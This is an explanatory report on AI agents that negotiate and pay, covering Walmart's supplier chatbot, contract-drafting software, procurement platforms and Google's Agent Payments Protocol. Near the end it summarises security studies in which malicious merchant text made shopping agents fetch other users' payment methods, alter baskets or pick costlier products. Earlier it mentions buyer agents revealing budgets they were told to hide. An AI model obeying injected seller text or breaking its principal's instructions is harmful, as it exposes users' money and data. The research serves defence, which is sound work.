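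Sellers have newer models as well. In *Toolflation* (2026), agents sell software tools to other agents and may edit their product descriptions between rounds. Grok 4.6 rewrote its description in every turn, Claude Opus 5 in 98 per cent of turns and GPT-5.6 Sol in 82 per cent. These rewrites aren't necessarily dishonest, but a buyer's agent in such a market reads advertising that another model has revised repeatedly. Tests with a fixed set of fake awards and reviews don't capture that.

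### Better prompts or better rules

The simplest remedy for first-proposal bias would be to tell the agent to collect three offers before paying. Some evidence suggests that such instructions can work. When Liang and Xu told agents how patient to be, and both sides knew these settings, the settings accounted for 90 per cent of the explained variation in how the two sides divided the gain. A firm can therefore tell its agent to act as if delay does no harm, even when the firm is in a hurry.

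But instructions work only if agents follow them, and the buyers who revealed their budgets had been told not to. Training may do more than instructions. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* proposes using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes during training, to make agents explore other buyers. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports that both feedback in the prompt and further training raised the share of negotiations ending in a deal. This is an improvement only if the additional deals are worth making, since a buyer who can't afford the camera, for example, should walk away.

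Agents do not always recognise when to give up. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading agents on tasks with limited resources and found them consistently too optimistic. The agents kept using resources on tasks that were unlikely to succeed when they should have warned the user, which resembles the deadlocks in the haggling experiments. Stronger agents were only somewhat better at judging their budgets.

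A rule outside the agent, like the safeguard that stopped Claude Sonnet 5, doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. Liang and Xu consider an automatic profit check necessary for weaker models. The check would have to run on the principal's side, because a marketplace would need to know a buyer's limit to enforce it, and the buyer wants to keep that limit secret. The check also wouldn't stop the $950 camera deal unless the software knew the listed price as well.

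The marketplace could collect proposals for ten seconds and then show them together in random order, so that a reply in one second has no advantage over a reply in nine. Some proposed designs for stock exchanges use auctions to remove the gain from speed in much the same way. A marketplace could also prevent double selling by withdrawing an item as soon as its seller accepts an offer.

Sealed bids would also remove the reward for replying first, but agents would still face a hard pricing problem. In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?*, Ahmed, Cai and colleagues at Visa (2026) tested 11 leading models as sellers in a sealed-bid market. The best made less than a third of the profit possible with perfect hindsight, a very demanding standard because the sellers could not see customers' preferences and demand sometimes shifted without warning.

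Rules about the form of an offer can help too. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) found better results when agents followed a structured protocol than when they just chatted. Such rules can also favour one side, so a marketplace that bans conversation may unintentionally move money between its users. When Liang and Xu allowed agents to exchange only numbers, the buyer's share rose from 41.9 to 51.3 per cent in negotiations between two copies of GPT-5-mini, while results for two of Google's models shifted towards the seller.

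*Magentic Marketplace* recommends that people keep control of important purchases while agents assist them. This protects against first-proposal bias only if the agent has gathered other offers. Otherwise Alice will probably approve the $12 dinner without knowing that a $9 offer would have arrived two seconds later.

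## Walmart's suppliers and automated contract talks: where business deals still wait

An assistant in Microsoft's simulated market could choose a restaurant and pay it without waiting for permission. A company buying shopping carts has to wait for the supplier's answer, and its own lawyers and finance staff may want to read the terms. Walmart started using software to conduct some of these negotiations in 2021.

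### Walmart's pilot in Canada

Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers. About a fifth had signed standard terms, often without negotiation, because a buyer's time would have cost more than negotiating could gain. In 2019 the company licensed negotiating software from Pactum, a start-up, and in January 2021 it began a three-month pilot in Canada. The main account is Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (2022). Michael DeWitt, who co-wrote the article, revived the project for Walmart International, so the figures come from someone with a stake in its success.

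Walmart limited the pilot to carts, fleet services and other things its stores use but don't sell. It invited about 100 suppliers, and 89 agreed to take part. The chatbot reached deals with 57 of them, or 64 per cent. Walmart had expected the project to pay for itself at 20 per cent. The deals covered about 57 per cent of all invited suppliers, although Talking Logistics' *Negotiating With A Chatbot* (2023) applies the 64 per cent figure to that group.

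Walmart saved 1.5 per cent on average and lengthened its payment terms to an average of 35 days. *Agentic Procurement* (2026), a report from the investment firm Activant Capital, says instead that Walmart lengthened them *by* 35 days. A supplier previously paid after 20 days would then wait 35 days longer, rather than the 15 implied by the original figure.

The negotiations took 11 days on average. Software can answer an offer in seconds, so most of that time probably passed while suppliers decided what to do. Among the suppliers that reached a deal and gave interviews afterwards, 83 per cent found the system easy to use and liked being able to make counteroffers and think at their own pace. The president of MIWE, which makes bakery equipment, contrasted this with meetings, where he often had to answer questions he hadn't seen beforehand.

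Those interviews left out the suppliers that failed to reach a deal, which may have been less pleased. Even among the successful ones, several would have preferred to negotiate face to face, and others disliked that the script didn't let them return to an earlier step.

According to a Bloomberg report cited in Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*, the chatbot did in days what could previously take several weeks. The pilot had no comparison group to test this. Walmart would not otherwise have negotiated with many of these suppliers, so the software mainly made those talks worthwhile.

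Walmart then extended the system to the United States, Chile and South Africa. By late 2022 the system had closed deals with 68 per cent of the suppliers approached, saving an average of 3 per cent, and could run 2,000 negotiations at once.

### Trading price against payment time

Walmart wanted to pay later or get a discount for paying early. In return, the chatbot could offer suppliers 30, 60 or 90 days' notice before ending a contract, which Walmart otherwise had the right to end immediately. It could also offer some suppliers the chance to sell more to Walmart in exchange for lower prices.

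Walmart's staff had to decide beforehand how much each gain was worth. For example, if Walmart paid a supplier after 10 days, the staff had to say what the company would give in return for paying after 15, 20, 30, 45 or 60 days. Buyers chose the suppliers and wrote the scenarios, and the legal department checked that the script and the resulting contract met company policy.

An invented example shows why the exchange rate matters. Suppose a supplier does $365,000 of cart repairs a year, or $1,000 a day. If Walmart pays after 35 days instead of 10, it holds an extra $25,000 at any given time. Borrowing that amount at 8 per cent costs the supplier $2,000 a year. If Walmart can borrow at 4 per cent, it gains only $1,000 a year from the delay, so longer terms alone leave the two companies worse off in total. The supplier should refuse unless it gets something worth at least $2,000 a year in return,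 such as a longer notice period.

With an early-payment discount, the supplier cuts its price in return for being paid sooner. If Walmart returns to paying after 10 days and the supplier cuts its price by 0.4 per cent, or $1,460, the supplier gains $540 and Walmart gains $460. A program can find such a deal only if somebody has told it what a day's delay is worth to Walmart, and the supplier has to know what a day's delay costs it.

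The 2021 chatbot followed structured scripts, so it had much less freedom than the AI agents in Project Deal. Harvard Business Review's account doesn't mention anyone approving each finished deal. Staff exercised almost all their control before the first message went out, by choosing the suppliers, the acceptable trades and the contract wording.

Pactum's current software keeps this arrangement. In an example from Pactum's *Capture savings your team could never reach*, an agent asks a supplier for a 2 per cent discount, the supplier offers 1.5 per cent, and the agent accepts because that is within the buyer's range. An offer outside the range goes to a member of staff.

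### What large buyers do now

Companies differ in whether a person must approve the final deal. Revilla and Saenz (2025), in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, report that Walmart uses AI to agree replenishment terms for cheap, frequently bought items without human approval. At Maersk, the shipping company, the software negotiates but an expert approves the final agreement. Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom have let AI systems act within set limits while people make the critical decisions. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) lists Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone together as companies running AI negotiators at scale, which hides this difference.

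Pactum reports more than 50,000 negotiations through its product for contacting many suppliers at once. It says 63 per cent of the suppliers contacted start negotiating, and a quarter of the agreements are signed within a day of the first email. That is much faster than Walmart's 11-day average, but it covers only the fastest quarter of agreements.

The company also claims to have won more than $21 million in discounts this way, or about $420 for each of 50,000 negotiations. Many of those negotiations sought later payment instead of a lower price. The deals at Honeywell, an industrial manufacturer, were larger. Pactum reports more than 2,500 negotiations there, covering nearly $500 million of spending, or about $200,000 each.

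Pactum says that 82 per cent of Walmart's suppliers preferred its software to a human negotiator, while Activant says roughly 75 per cent did. Neither figure comes with a number of respondents. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* notes, though, that companies trying to win new business often suspect the buyer is using automated negotiation only to push down its current supplier's price.

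Recent public evidence about Walmart comes largely from Pactum. Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants’ jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) cites Pactum's website for its account of thousands of suppliers accepting longer payment terms. The Walmart spokesperson quoted in the article discussed a different tool, Wally, an assistant that helps the retailer's merchants with data entry and analysis.

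Other vendors keep people closer to the talks. Duvo.ai answers suppliers' price proposals for retailers, but hands over to staff if a supplier becomes angry or rejects too many offers. Its chief executive told Modern Retail, "You cannot expect this to be fully autonomous". Vendr's *The Authority on Software Pricing Transparency* describes software in which a customer approves the strategy and target before the agent contacts a seller. That approval adds one wait at the start, but the customer doesn't have to join each exchange.

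### Two laptops and a confidentiality agreement

Walmart's chatbot negotiated with people, but on 7 November 2023 Luminance, a British legal-software company, showed reporters two programs negotiating a non-disclosure agreement with each other. Luminance (2023) called it the first time AI had completely automated a contract negotiation between two opposing parties. Trading programs had been making contracts without people for years, including the contracts disputed in *Quoine v B2C2*, so the claim makes sense only for contracts written in ordinary legal language.

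In Legal Dive's account, the laptop of Luminance's general counsel, Harry Borovick, received the agreement as a Word attachment to an email. The program opened the file, marked and rewrote risky clauses, and cut a six-year term to three years. The other program could accept each change or propose another. After a few minutes, the two programs had a version within both their limits. Law Gazette reports that the system then sent that version to DocuSign, an electronic signature service, which returned it to the two parties to check and sign.

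Accounts differ on whether the agreement was real. Law Gazette names a Luminance customer as the other party, and a later Luminance post (2023) calls the document a "real-life NDA". Digital Watch's *Luminance Autopilot first AI to successfully negotiate a contract without human intervention* describes a simulation between two imaginary legal entities. Luminance arranged the event in either case and supplied the software for both sides. Its managing director writes in TechRadar's *What happens when AI negotiates with AI?* that the company set up two instances of its platform, each drawing on one business's earlier contracts.

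Agreement was easier in this demonstration because both sides had entered their limits before the talks began, and neither program had to deal with a competitor's system that might mislead it. A non-disclosure agreement also usually involves no price negotiation. The demonstration is decent evidence that software can turn two companies' standard positions into an acceptable text within minutes, but weak evidence that it could negotiate a $5 million supply contract with an opponent that wants to win.

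The few minutes also covered only the drafting, which came after the limits were set and before the final check and signatures. CNBC's *An AI just negotiated a contract for the first time ever* (2023) quotes Luminance's complaint that sales staff often wait for lawyers to finish these agreements. Automated drafting would remove part of that wait, but staff would still have to wait for signatures.

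Luminance's newer product, Lumi Go, generally automates only one side of a negotiation. According to Sacra's *Luminance Automates Contract Negotiation*, the other side receives the draft in a Word-based workspace, edits it, and immediately sees which changes are likely to be acceptable. Revilla and Saenz report that the chipmaker AMD uses another Luminance tool to mark up non-disclosure agreements autonomously. A more cautious utilities company in their research lets the software draft a renewal contract and perhaps the accompanying email, but staff decide whether to send them.

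### When the supplier has software too

Some companies now run purchases with software on both sides. The clearest figures come from Keelvar, whose platform lets a company describe what it needs and have suppliers compete for the order. In *The Two-Sided Agentic Market in Enterprise Procurement* (2026), Keelvar's founder, Alan Holland, counts 74 events with software on both sides in December 2025, the first month they occurred, and 1,420 in July 2026, about 8 per cent of that month's total. He warns that the monthly counts are uneven and considers the three-month average of 668 a better guide.

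The suppliers' software is simpler than "negotiation" might suggest. A supplier encodes its pricing logic, such as base freight rates, surcharges and volume discounts, once. The program calculates a bid for each request and can revise it after automated feedback. This works for transport, parcels and packaging, where the price follows a formula. A haulier's program can quote for an urgent load at two in the morning without needing to discuss the load or persuade anyone.

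The 1,420 events are also not a count of deals that software closed by itself, because Keelvar's agents recommend a winner and Holland advises companies to require human approval above a spending threshold. When a person approves the award, software has acted for both sides only during the bidding.

Keelvar reports that the average event on its platform took about 26 days in early 2023 and under two days in mid-2026, with half now finishing within about two hours. The average fell partly because the mix of events changed. Agents now run about 90 per cent of events, many of them small purchases for which companies previously held no competition. If those events all took two hours and the remaining tenth, run by people, took 18 days, the overall average would be just under two days, even though the human-run events had become only moderately faster. Keelvar also reports that existing events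 take 78 per cent less time when customers move them from staff to agents, which would be a real gain in speed if an outside measurement confirmed it.

Activant, an investor, says the market largely lacks seller's agents that can answer a buyer's agent with a counteroffer, and it calls this gap an opportunity. Researchers have built prototypes of such agents. In MACH Alliance's *When Your Agent Negotiates Against Someone Else's* (2026), a fictional retailer's agent tries to buy 100 tents for up to $94 each and must hide that limit from the suppliers' agents.

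The buyer's agent negotiated with three suppliers at once. Without another rule, the first supplier to send an acceptable reply got the order, as often happened in Microsoft's market. The developers therefore told the agent to wait for every supplier's final answer before accepting an offer. In their standard run, this let the agent choose an offer of $91.68 a tent over one of $92.24.

Hiding the limit was harder because the agents explained their offers in ordinary sentences, and one agent once revealed a private figure by writing it as "9.168k". The developers added a test that looks for the number in any form and blocks a new version of the software if the number appears.

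The developers also required a person to approve any payment above $9,100. The standard order costs $9,168, so it always waits for approval. In runs where language models did the bargaining, between 53 and 64 per cent of deals waited too. The developers chose this awkward threshold on purpose, but a real company could easily do the same by accident. Its agents might then agree a price in minutes, only for the deal to wait days for a manager to read the request.

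### Six days out of thirty

Consider a purchase that takes 30 days, of which bargaining takes six. All the numbers in the table are illustrative.

| Stage | People do everything | Software bargains | Software also checks the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the purchase request | 3 days | 3 days | minutes |
| Vetting the supplier | 8 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| Bargaining | 6 days | minutes | minutes |
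| Legal review | 6 days | 6 days | 6 days |
| Budget approval | 4 days | 4 days | 4 days |
| Signature | 3 days | 3 days | 3 days |
| Total | 30 days | about 24 days | about 21 days |

The bargaining becomes hundreds of times faster, but the company gets its contract only 20 per cent sooner. A better negotiating agent can't improve on this, because there is no more bargaining time to remove. The gain is smaller still if stages overlap. If the finance department normally considers the budget during those six days of bargaining, the deal may have to wait just as long for its decision once the agents have finished.

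Independent figures for each stage are hard to find. SpotDraft's benchmark for procurement contracts doesn't show how much of the time is spent bargaining, and World Commerce & Contracting counts the departments involved, not the days each one takes. An executive at a car manufacturer told BCG, the consulting firm, that early AI pilots had saved time but had no commercial effect until the company redesigned its whole purchasing process.

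Vendors have therefore started to automate the steps before bargaining. In March, Pactum (2026) introduced software that checks whether a requisition (an employee's request to buy something) is complete and follows company policy, whether the supplier is preferred, and whether the price matches the approved list. It can correct some errors itself and flag others to a buyer.

Pactum's *What If Every Purchase Requisition Arrived Complete and Compliant?* claims that this cuts a two-to-four-day step to two to four minutes. In the table, it would take another three days off the total. Pactum says the software ran more than one million checks within months of its launch, and in October Pactum (2026) advertised another agent as making the purchase-request stage 90 per cent shorter. No outside group appears to have verified these figures. The 90 per cent figure also covers only the request stage,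 not the whole time until the goods arrive.

Whether the company loses anything depends on what its reviewers did in those two to four days. Pactum's *Two Days To Seconds* describes people who learn which checks tend to find problems and give the others a quick scan. Pactum has an obvious interest in this description, but anyone who has approved a long queue of requests will recognise it. Software can compare every price with the list, but it could approve a forklift for a warehouse that closes in the spring if nobody had entered the closure.

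### Who has to say yes

The days left in the table belong to people whose job is to prevent particular losses.

Supplier vetting confirms that a seller exists, can deliver, and owns the bank account where it wants to be paid. The buyer may also check for sanctions or missing insurance. Walmart's pilot used suppliers the company had already approved, so the 11 days don't include vetting. The tent prototype vetted suppliers in software. One supplier advertised the lowest prices, but its credentials failed the check and the buyer's agent never contacted it.

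Budget approval confirms that the money is available and that the person responsible for it wants to spend it this way. Signing authority is a separate permission that determines who may commit the company. Many firms set it by amount, so a department manager might sign for up to $10,000, a director for up to $100,000, and only the chief executive for more. A marketing manager with $50,000 left in her budget may lack the authority to sign a five-year contract at $9,000 a year, because it commits the company to $45,000.

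Separation of duties means that no single person can order goods, confirm their arrival and pay for them. An employee who could do all three could invent a supplier and pay himself. Accounts staff often compare the order, the delivery record and the invoice before paying, a check called a three-way match.

An agent that chooses the supplier, agrees the price and releases the payment would combine these duties again. A successful prompt injection at the first step could then affect every later step, including the payment. Splitting the work among three agents helps only if they don't all rely on the same corrupted record or share an administrator. A customer that uses one vendor for both checking requests and negotiating has some reason to keep the payment check outside that vendor's system.

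Activant argues that large companies have a head start over consumers because they can apply their existing approval limits, purchasing cards and three-way matching to agents. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, is less optimistic, saying that most companies have never written down how they make purchasing decisions in enough detail for software to follow. A $10,000 limit is easy to encode, but experienced employees also know why the limit exists and when to ask for advice on a $4,000 purchase.

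Some of these steps will get much faster anyway. A company can vet its suppliers once and reuse the result, reserve a budget before talks begin, and let a director sign the conditions for 200 small contracts in one sitting. The Agent Payments Protocol's signed mandates apply the same idea to payments. Ahold Delhaize USA, a supermarket group and Pactum customer, says its agents work within guardrails (CPOstrategy, 2026). When a company approves conditions in advance, one decision covers many deals, so an error in the conditions affects all of them.

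### Purchases that add up

Long before AI, employees could get around preapproved spending limits by splitting orders. A manager who may sign for up to $10,000 can buy $40,000 of equipment in five orders of $8,000. Company rules usually forbid this because nobody has approved the total, even though each signature is valid.

An agent could do the same without intending to evade the rule. Thoughtworks gives the example of ten permitted purchases that together make a company dependent on one supplier, expose sensitive data to several services, or create overlapping obligations. While Kaspar Korjus, Pactum's co-founder, told Raconteur that small contracts are worth negotiating because they can add up, the obligations in those contracts add up too.

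The notice periods in Walmart's pilot show how small concessions could add up to a large commitment, although nothing suggests that they did. A 90-day notice period with one supplier is a minor inconvenience. But suppose a retailer's software agrees to the same notice period with 2,000 service firms, each charging a fixed $5,000 a month. If the retailer later wants to end all these contracts, it will owe each firm $15,000 for three more months, or $30 million in total. The retailer would have given up much of its ability to end the contracts quickly, even though each one was within the limits set for the software.

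The usual reply is that rules can cover totals as well as single deals. In the tent prototype, all the agent's negotiations share one budget, which limits both what it may agree to and what it may pay. The agent could also reserve money before each deal, as *Provable Authority* proposes. The retailer could add up the notice payments it would owe and stop offering 90 days once they reached $5 million, which in this example would happen at the 334th supplier.

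This reply works for anything the company has decided to count. Monthly spending is the easiest total to track, but often the wrong one. Ten three-year software subscriptions at $9,000 a year each cost $7,500 a month but commit the company to $270,000. Thoughtworks wants the limits to cover renewals, exclusivity, access to data and the cost of changing supplier, as well as spending. A program can easily tally renewal dates, but it is much harder to write a rule that recognises when several small suppliers have become essential to the same factory, particularly if their contracts belong to different departments.

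Requiring a person to approve every purchase would bring back the delay without solving the problem, because someone who sees one $8,000 order at a time can also miss the pattern. Thoughtworks recommends extra checks for new suppliers, long contracts, sensitive data and unusual changes in buying, and human approval for some irreversible commitments whatever their value. Someone also has to review all the deals together from time to time. The developers of the tent prototype expect a company to discover an agent's poor bargains at its quarterly spending review, if at all. Because the software can hold 2,000 negotiations at once, a review after every 100 signed contracts would find a pattern much sooner than one every three months.

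## The Agent Payments Protocol: approval signed in advance

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is a set of rules for giving shops and payment companies signed proof of what an agent's owner permitted. A company can check its own agent's orders against its budgets and records, but a shop that receives an order from a stranger's agent has no such records. Without signed proof, neither the shop nor the bank that issued the owner's card can tell whether the owner wanted the goods.

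Version 0.1 dealt mainly with purchases in which the buyer personally approves the final basket. Version 0.2, which Google released in April 2026, lets an agent complete a purchase while the buyer is away. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* gives the example of an agent buying scarce goods as soon as they go on sale. Google donated the protocol the same month to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association known for its work on passkeys.

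### Five roles and two kinds of mandate

The core specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides a purchase among five roles. One company may play several of them.

| Role | What it does | Who might play it |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds products, assembles the basket and makes the purchase | The user's AI assistant |
| Trusted surface | Shows the user the terms and obtains consent | A confirmation screen in a wallet or banking app |
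| Credential provider | Holds the user's payment details and checks that the agent may use them | A digital wallet |
| Merchant | Sets the price and checks that the agent may buy these items | A ticket seller |
| Merchant payment processor | Checks that the payment belongs to this basket and takes the money | The seller's card-payment company |

Under the specification, the shopping agent is expected to contain a language model, the trusted surface must not contain one, and the other three roles may use one.

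A mandate is a digitally signed record of what an agent may buy or pay. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, and the signature stops matching if anyone changes the record. The Checkout Mandate proves to the merchant that the agent may buy the items in the basket. The Payment Mandate proves to the credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network that the agent may pay for them.

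Each mandate has an open and a closed form. An open mandate sets conditions, such as a maximum price or a list of permitted sellers, before a basket exists. A closed mandate authorises one finished basket or the exact payment for it.

The merchant signs the basket too, including its prices. Software then computes a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the signed basket changes. Both closed mandates contain this code, so an agent can't use the approval for a €90 basket to pay for a €900 one.

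Splitting the mandates also limits what each party learns. The price limit belongs in the Payment Mandate, which the agent presents only after the merchant has signed the basket. The seller can therefore set a price without knowing the buyer's maximum, although an agent could still reveal it in conversation, as many did in the haggling experiments.

### Approving a finished basket

In the human-present flow, the user sees the final basket and approves it. AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out the steps:

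1. The user asks for something, and the agent assembles a basket with the merchant.
2. The merchant signs the basket and asks for a mandate.
3. The agent retrieves the user's payment options from the credential provider and picks one.
4. The agent drafts both closed mandates and sends them to the trusted surface.
5. The trusted surface displays them. The user consents, with a fingerprint for example, and the trusted surface signs both mandates with the user's key.
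6. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which verifies it and issues a payment token, a code that the merchant can use to collect this payment.
7. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the merchant, which compares the mandate with the current basket and starts the payment.
8. The payment processor checks that the Payment Mandate matches the basket. It then returns a signed payment receipt, and the merchant returns one for the order.

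The "user's key" in step 5 may not belong to the user. AP2 allows two arrangements. In the first, the user signs with a digital credential from an issuer that the merchant trusts, such as a bank. In the second, the company that provides the agent shows the terms on its own screen, records the user's consent and signs with its own key. The second is simpler to set up, but the merchant has to trust the company's word that the user agreed. In a dispute, the record of the user's consent may therefore come from the same company that supplied the agent.

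According to AP2 itself, an ordinary web checkout can often replace this flow, because the user approves the finished purchase either way. The protocol adds more when the user isn't there to review the basket.

### Approving the conditions instead

In the human-not-present flow, the agent turns the user's request into conditions and drafts an open Checkout Mandate and an open Payment Mandate. The trusted surface shows both to the user, obtains consent and signs them with the user's key, after which the user leaves. Each mandate contains the agent's public key, which others can use to check the agent's signature, so a thief who copied the mandates could not use them without the agent's matching secret key.

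Later, the agent assembles a basket and the merchant signs it. The agent chooses the open mandates that apply, then drafts and signs the closed ones itself. It sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the credential provider, which checks the signatures and every condition on the payment before issuing a token. The merchant then receives the token with the open and closed Checkout Mandates and checks the conditions on the items and the seller. The payment processor makes the same final check as before.

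No person sees the finished basket before the money moves, so if the merchant also accepts orders automatically, the purchase is an agent-to-agent transaction.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes an example in which an agent buys limited-edition trainers for $199, under a $200 limit. According to the example's timestamps, the agent signed the closed Payment Mandate 13 seconds after the open mandates were created, and the closed Checkout Mandate six seconds after that. The timestamps give a rough idea of how quickly the steps could follow one another, but they weren't measured in a real shop, where the agent might wait days for the trainers to go on sale.

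### Two concert tickets for up to €120

Suppose a user wants two concert tickets for no more than €120 in total, from either of two invented sellers, North Tickets and Hall Direct, before 18:00 today. The open Checkout Mandate lists the acceptable tickets by product number, sets the quantity at two and names both sellers. The open Payment Mandate allows up to 12,000 cents, names the same sellers as payees and refers to the open Checkout Mandate. Both mandates expire at 18:00.

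The table shows three ways the afternoon could go. In the last, the user has added a condition that the seats be within ten rows of the stage.

| What North Tickets offers at 14:10 | Total | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Two seats at €54 each, plus a €6 fee | €114 | Every condition holds, so the agent buys them |
| Two seats at €57 each, plus an €8 fee | €122 | The credential provider refuses to issue a token |
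| Two seats in row eight at €54 each, plus a €6 fee | €114 | The seller's software can't check the row condition, so the user has to return |

In the €122 offer, the seats alone cost €114, so an agent that checked only the advertised price would treat them as within the limit. The credential provider compares the whole payment, 12,200 cents, with the limit and returns the error `invalid_mandate`. That attempt ends, but another offer could still succeed before the deadline. The €114 offer would also fail if it came at 18:05, because the mandates would have expired.

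The row condition is harder because AP2's standard conditions cover products, sellers, amounts, dates and the like, but not distance. Yet AP2's documentation gives the example of a user who wants two tickets close to the main stage. Developers may define new types of condition. If North Tickets' software doesn't recognise the new type, it returns `unresolved_constraint` and has to treat the condition as failed, even though row eight is what the user wanted.

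This error can bring the user back into the purchase. The trusted surface shows the finished basket, including the row number, and the user approves the closed mandates in person. The rest follows the human-present flow. Waiting for the user delays the purchase, so if the user is in a meeting until three o'clock, somebody else may have bought the seats by then.

The agent could have avoided the interruption by listing only the product numbers of tickets in the first ten rows, if the seller had already published separate numbers for those rows. Otherwise, making more detailed requests gives a user more protection but also more interruptions.

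### Why a language model may not do the checking

AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so AP2 treats every agent and language model as a potential attacker. Every check in the specification must therefore run in deterministic code, which always gives the same result for the same input. This applies even when a merchant's agent uses a language model to talk to customers.

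A language model might accept the €122 offer because the description said the fee was refundable, or because it misread the total. A line of code that compares 12,200 cents with 12,000 will reject the offer every time, regardless of the description. AP2 also suggests putting such code in front of the agent's signing key, so that when the model requests a signature, a separate program checks the closed mandate first.

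Deterministic code can still be wrong every time. AP2's documentation defines the limit on a payment in cents, but the example beside that definition gives a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. A developer who followed the definition would write the €120 ticket limit as 12,000. If the credential provider's software followed the example, it would read this as €12,000. Both companies could test their own software thoroughly and still miss the mismatch.

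### Short expiry and limits on reuse

An open mandate is riskier than a closed one because it could apply to many baskets. AP2 recommends giving it the shortest lifetime that lets the agent finish the task. In the trainers example, the open mandates last one hour.

An expiry of 18:00 stops the agent from buying concert tickets at midnight, after the user has made other plans. But an agent waiting for a pair of shoes to drop below $100 may need a mandate that lasts for weeks, and the user might buy the shoes elsewhere in that time. AP2 recommends that agents notify users about what they are doing and give them a way to manage active mandates. It doesn't specify how users could manage them from another company's app, such as the bank's, where they may have signed them.

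The hash prevents an agent from using one closed mandate for two baskets, but the agent could still sign two closed mandates under the same open one. If North Tickets and Hall Direct both released seats at 14:10, it might buy from both. Each €114 purchase would be within the limit, but the user would end up with four tickets for €228.

AP2 therefore prohibits the agent from presenting an open mandate again until it has a signed receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. If North Tickets takes 30 seconds to refuse an order, the agent has to wait that long before it can submit one to Hall Direct, and the seats there may sell out in the meantime.

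The rule also relies partly on the shopping agent, which AP2 otherwise treats as a potential attacker. Under AP2, developers are supposed to protect the receipts from the agent's language model, and credential providers, card networks and payment processors may reject overlapping mandates but don't have to. Having the credential provider track each open mandate is the better safeguard, because a manipulated agent can't skip that check.

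For repeat purchases, the user can sign a condition that allows reuse, such as once a month for up to 12 months, within a total budget. Someone then has to add up the earlier payments before approving the next one.

### What the specification leaves out

Version 0.2 of AP2 has no rules for delegation from one shopping agent to another, although according to its documentation the protocol could in principle support it. Suppose the user's assistant passes the ticket search to a specialist agent. The open mandates contain the assistant's key, so the specialist can find seats but can't sign for them. A developer could have the specialist search and the assistant sign, or invent a private method of delegation that most sellers wouldn't recognise.

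AP2 describes how to check the records after something goes wrong. An investigator recomputes the hash from the signed basket, then confirms that both mandates match it and that each receipt refers to the right mandate. The records then serve as evidence of what the user and the other parties saw.

The specification doesn't cover who decides the dispute, who bears the loss, how long anyone must keep the records or how a bank gets the Checkout Mandate from a shop. If the €114 seats turn out to be behind a pillar, the mandates will show that the user permitted tickets of that type from that seller. Whether the user gets the money back depends on the seller's terms, the law and the card's dispute rules.

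AP2 also does not cover how an agent works out what its user wants. The agent writes the conditions, and the user has to notice any mistakes when reviewing them on the trusted surface. If the tickets for Friday's and Saturday's concerts have similar names, a user who asked for Saturday could sign a mandate for Friday, and every later check would succeed.

### A valid signature on a bad choice

Suppose Hall Direct has equivalent seats for €96, but the agent pays North Tickets €114. The mandates are valid, but the user is €18 worse off. AP2 can prove that the user allowed the purchase, but not that the agent compared the offers sensibly or that no seller influenced the comparison with a misleading description.

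Several security teams have shown that the second possibility is realistic. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), which tested version 0.1, found that mandates protect the execution of a purchase but not the reasoning behind it. The experiment consisted of only ten trials of a single shopping task, but later work on version 0.2 reached a similar conclusion. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) catalogued 48 threats and rated eight as high risk in at least one way of deploying the protocol. They demonstrated all eight on a test system and proposed a remedy for each.

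*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) gives the most detailed measurements, from tests of the small Gemini models that AP2's sample agents use by default. In 90 per cent of attempts, text from a malicious merchant made the agents look up another user's payment methods, and in 56 per cent it made them assemble a basket that differed from what the user had seen. In 73.3 per cent of attempts, the agents chose a more expensive product after reading a misleading claim that contained no instruction.

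A model that ignores instructions in product descriptions may still be misled by a false claim about the product. The misleading claim worked on all 17 Google models in the study, at varying rates, but it misled one model from another company only 1.2 per cent of the time. Louck and colleagues found that neither a model's price nor its general ability predicted its resistance, so shoppers have no easy way to choose a safe one.

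According to AP2's documentation, an agent may choose badly, but the signed conditions limit the damage. In the ticket example, a manipulated agent can't spend €500, pay an unknown seller or order ten seats. If the cheapest acceptable seats cost €96, the user can overpay by at most €24 on a single purchase.

This is a good reply when the conditions are tight, but it is weaker for a request such as "a decent laptop for under €1,000". A suitable machine might cost €600, and the agent could waste €400 without breaking a rule. A lower limit would reduce the possible loss but might leave the user without a laptop.

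The conditions also have to be filled in. Louck and colleagues report that AP2's sample agent for human-present purchases leaves them empty, and the software treats an empty list as one with no violations. The sample agent for purchases made while the user is absent does set a price range and a list of payees. Conditions are still useful when the user will see the basket, because a user who sees only €114 seats doesn't know about the €96 ones.

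The researchers propose adding checks that stop the agent from looking up anyone else's payment methods and compare each line of the basket with the listing the agent displayed. In their tests, these checks blocked the attacks on payment methods and baskets without rejecting any honest purchases.

The same layer can't block the misleading claim, because the product, price and basket all match. It asks the user to confirm any spending they hadn't authorised, so the purchase again has to wait for their approval. Stating a budget removes the extra interruptions, presumably because spending within it counts as authorised. If so, the user with a €120 budget would again not be told that they were paying €114 instead of €96. To catch that, the agent would have to show the offers it had rejected, or a second program would have to compare prices independently.

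### Verifiable Intent and the work at FIDO

Mastercard and Google have developed Verifiable Intent, a companion to AP2 that keeps a tamper-evident record of what a user authorised an agent to do. Mastercard contributed it to the FIDO Alliance alongside AP2. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) quotes Mastercard's chief digital officer, Pablo Fourez, describing it as a shared record that the whole payments industry can rely on. Louck and colleagues point out that the record provides proof after a purchase but doesn't prevent one.

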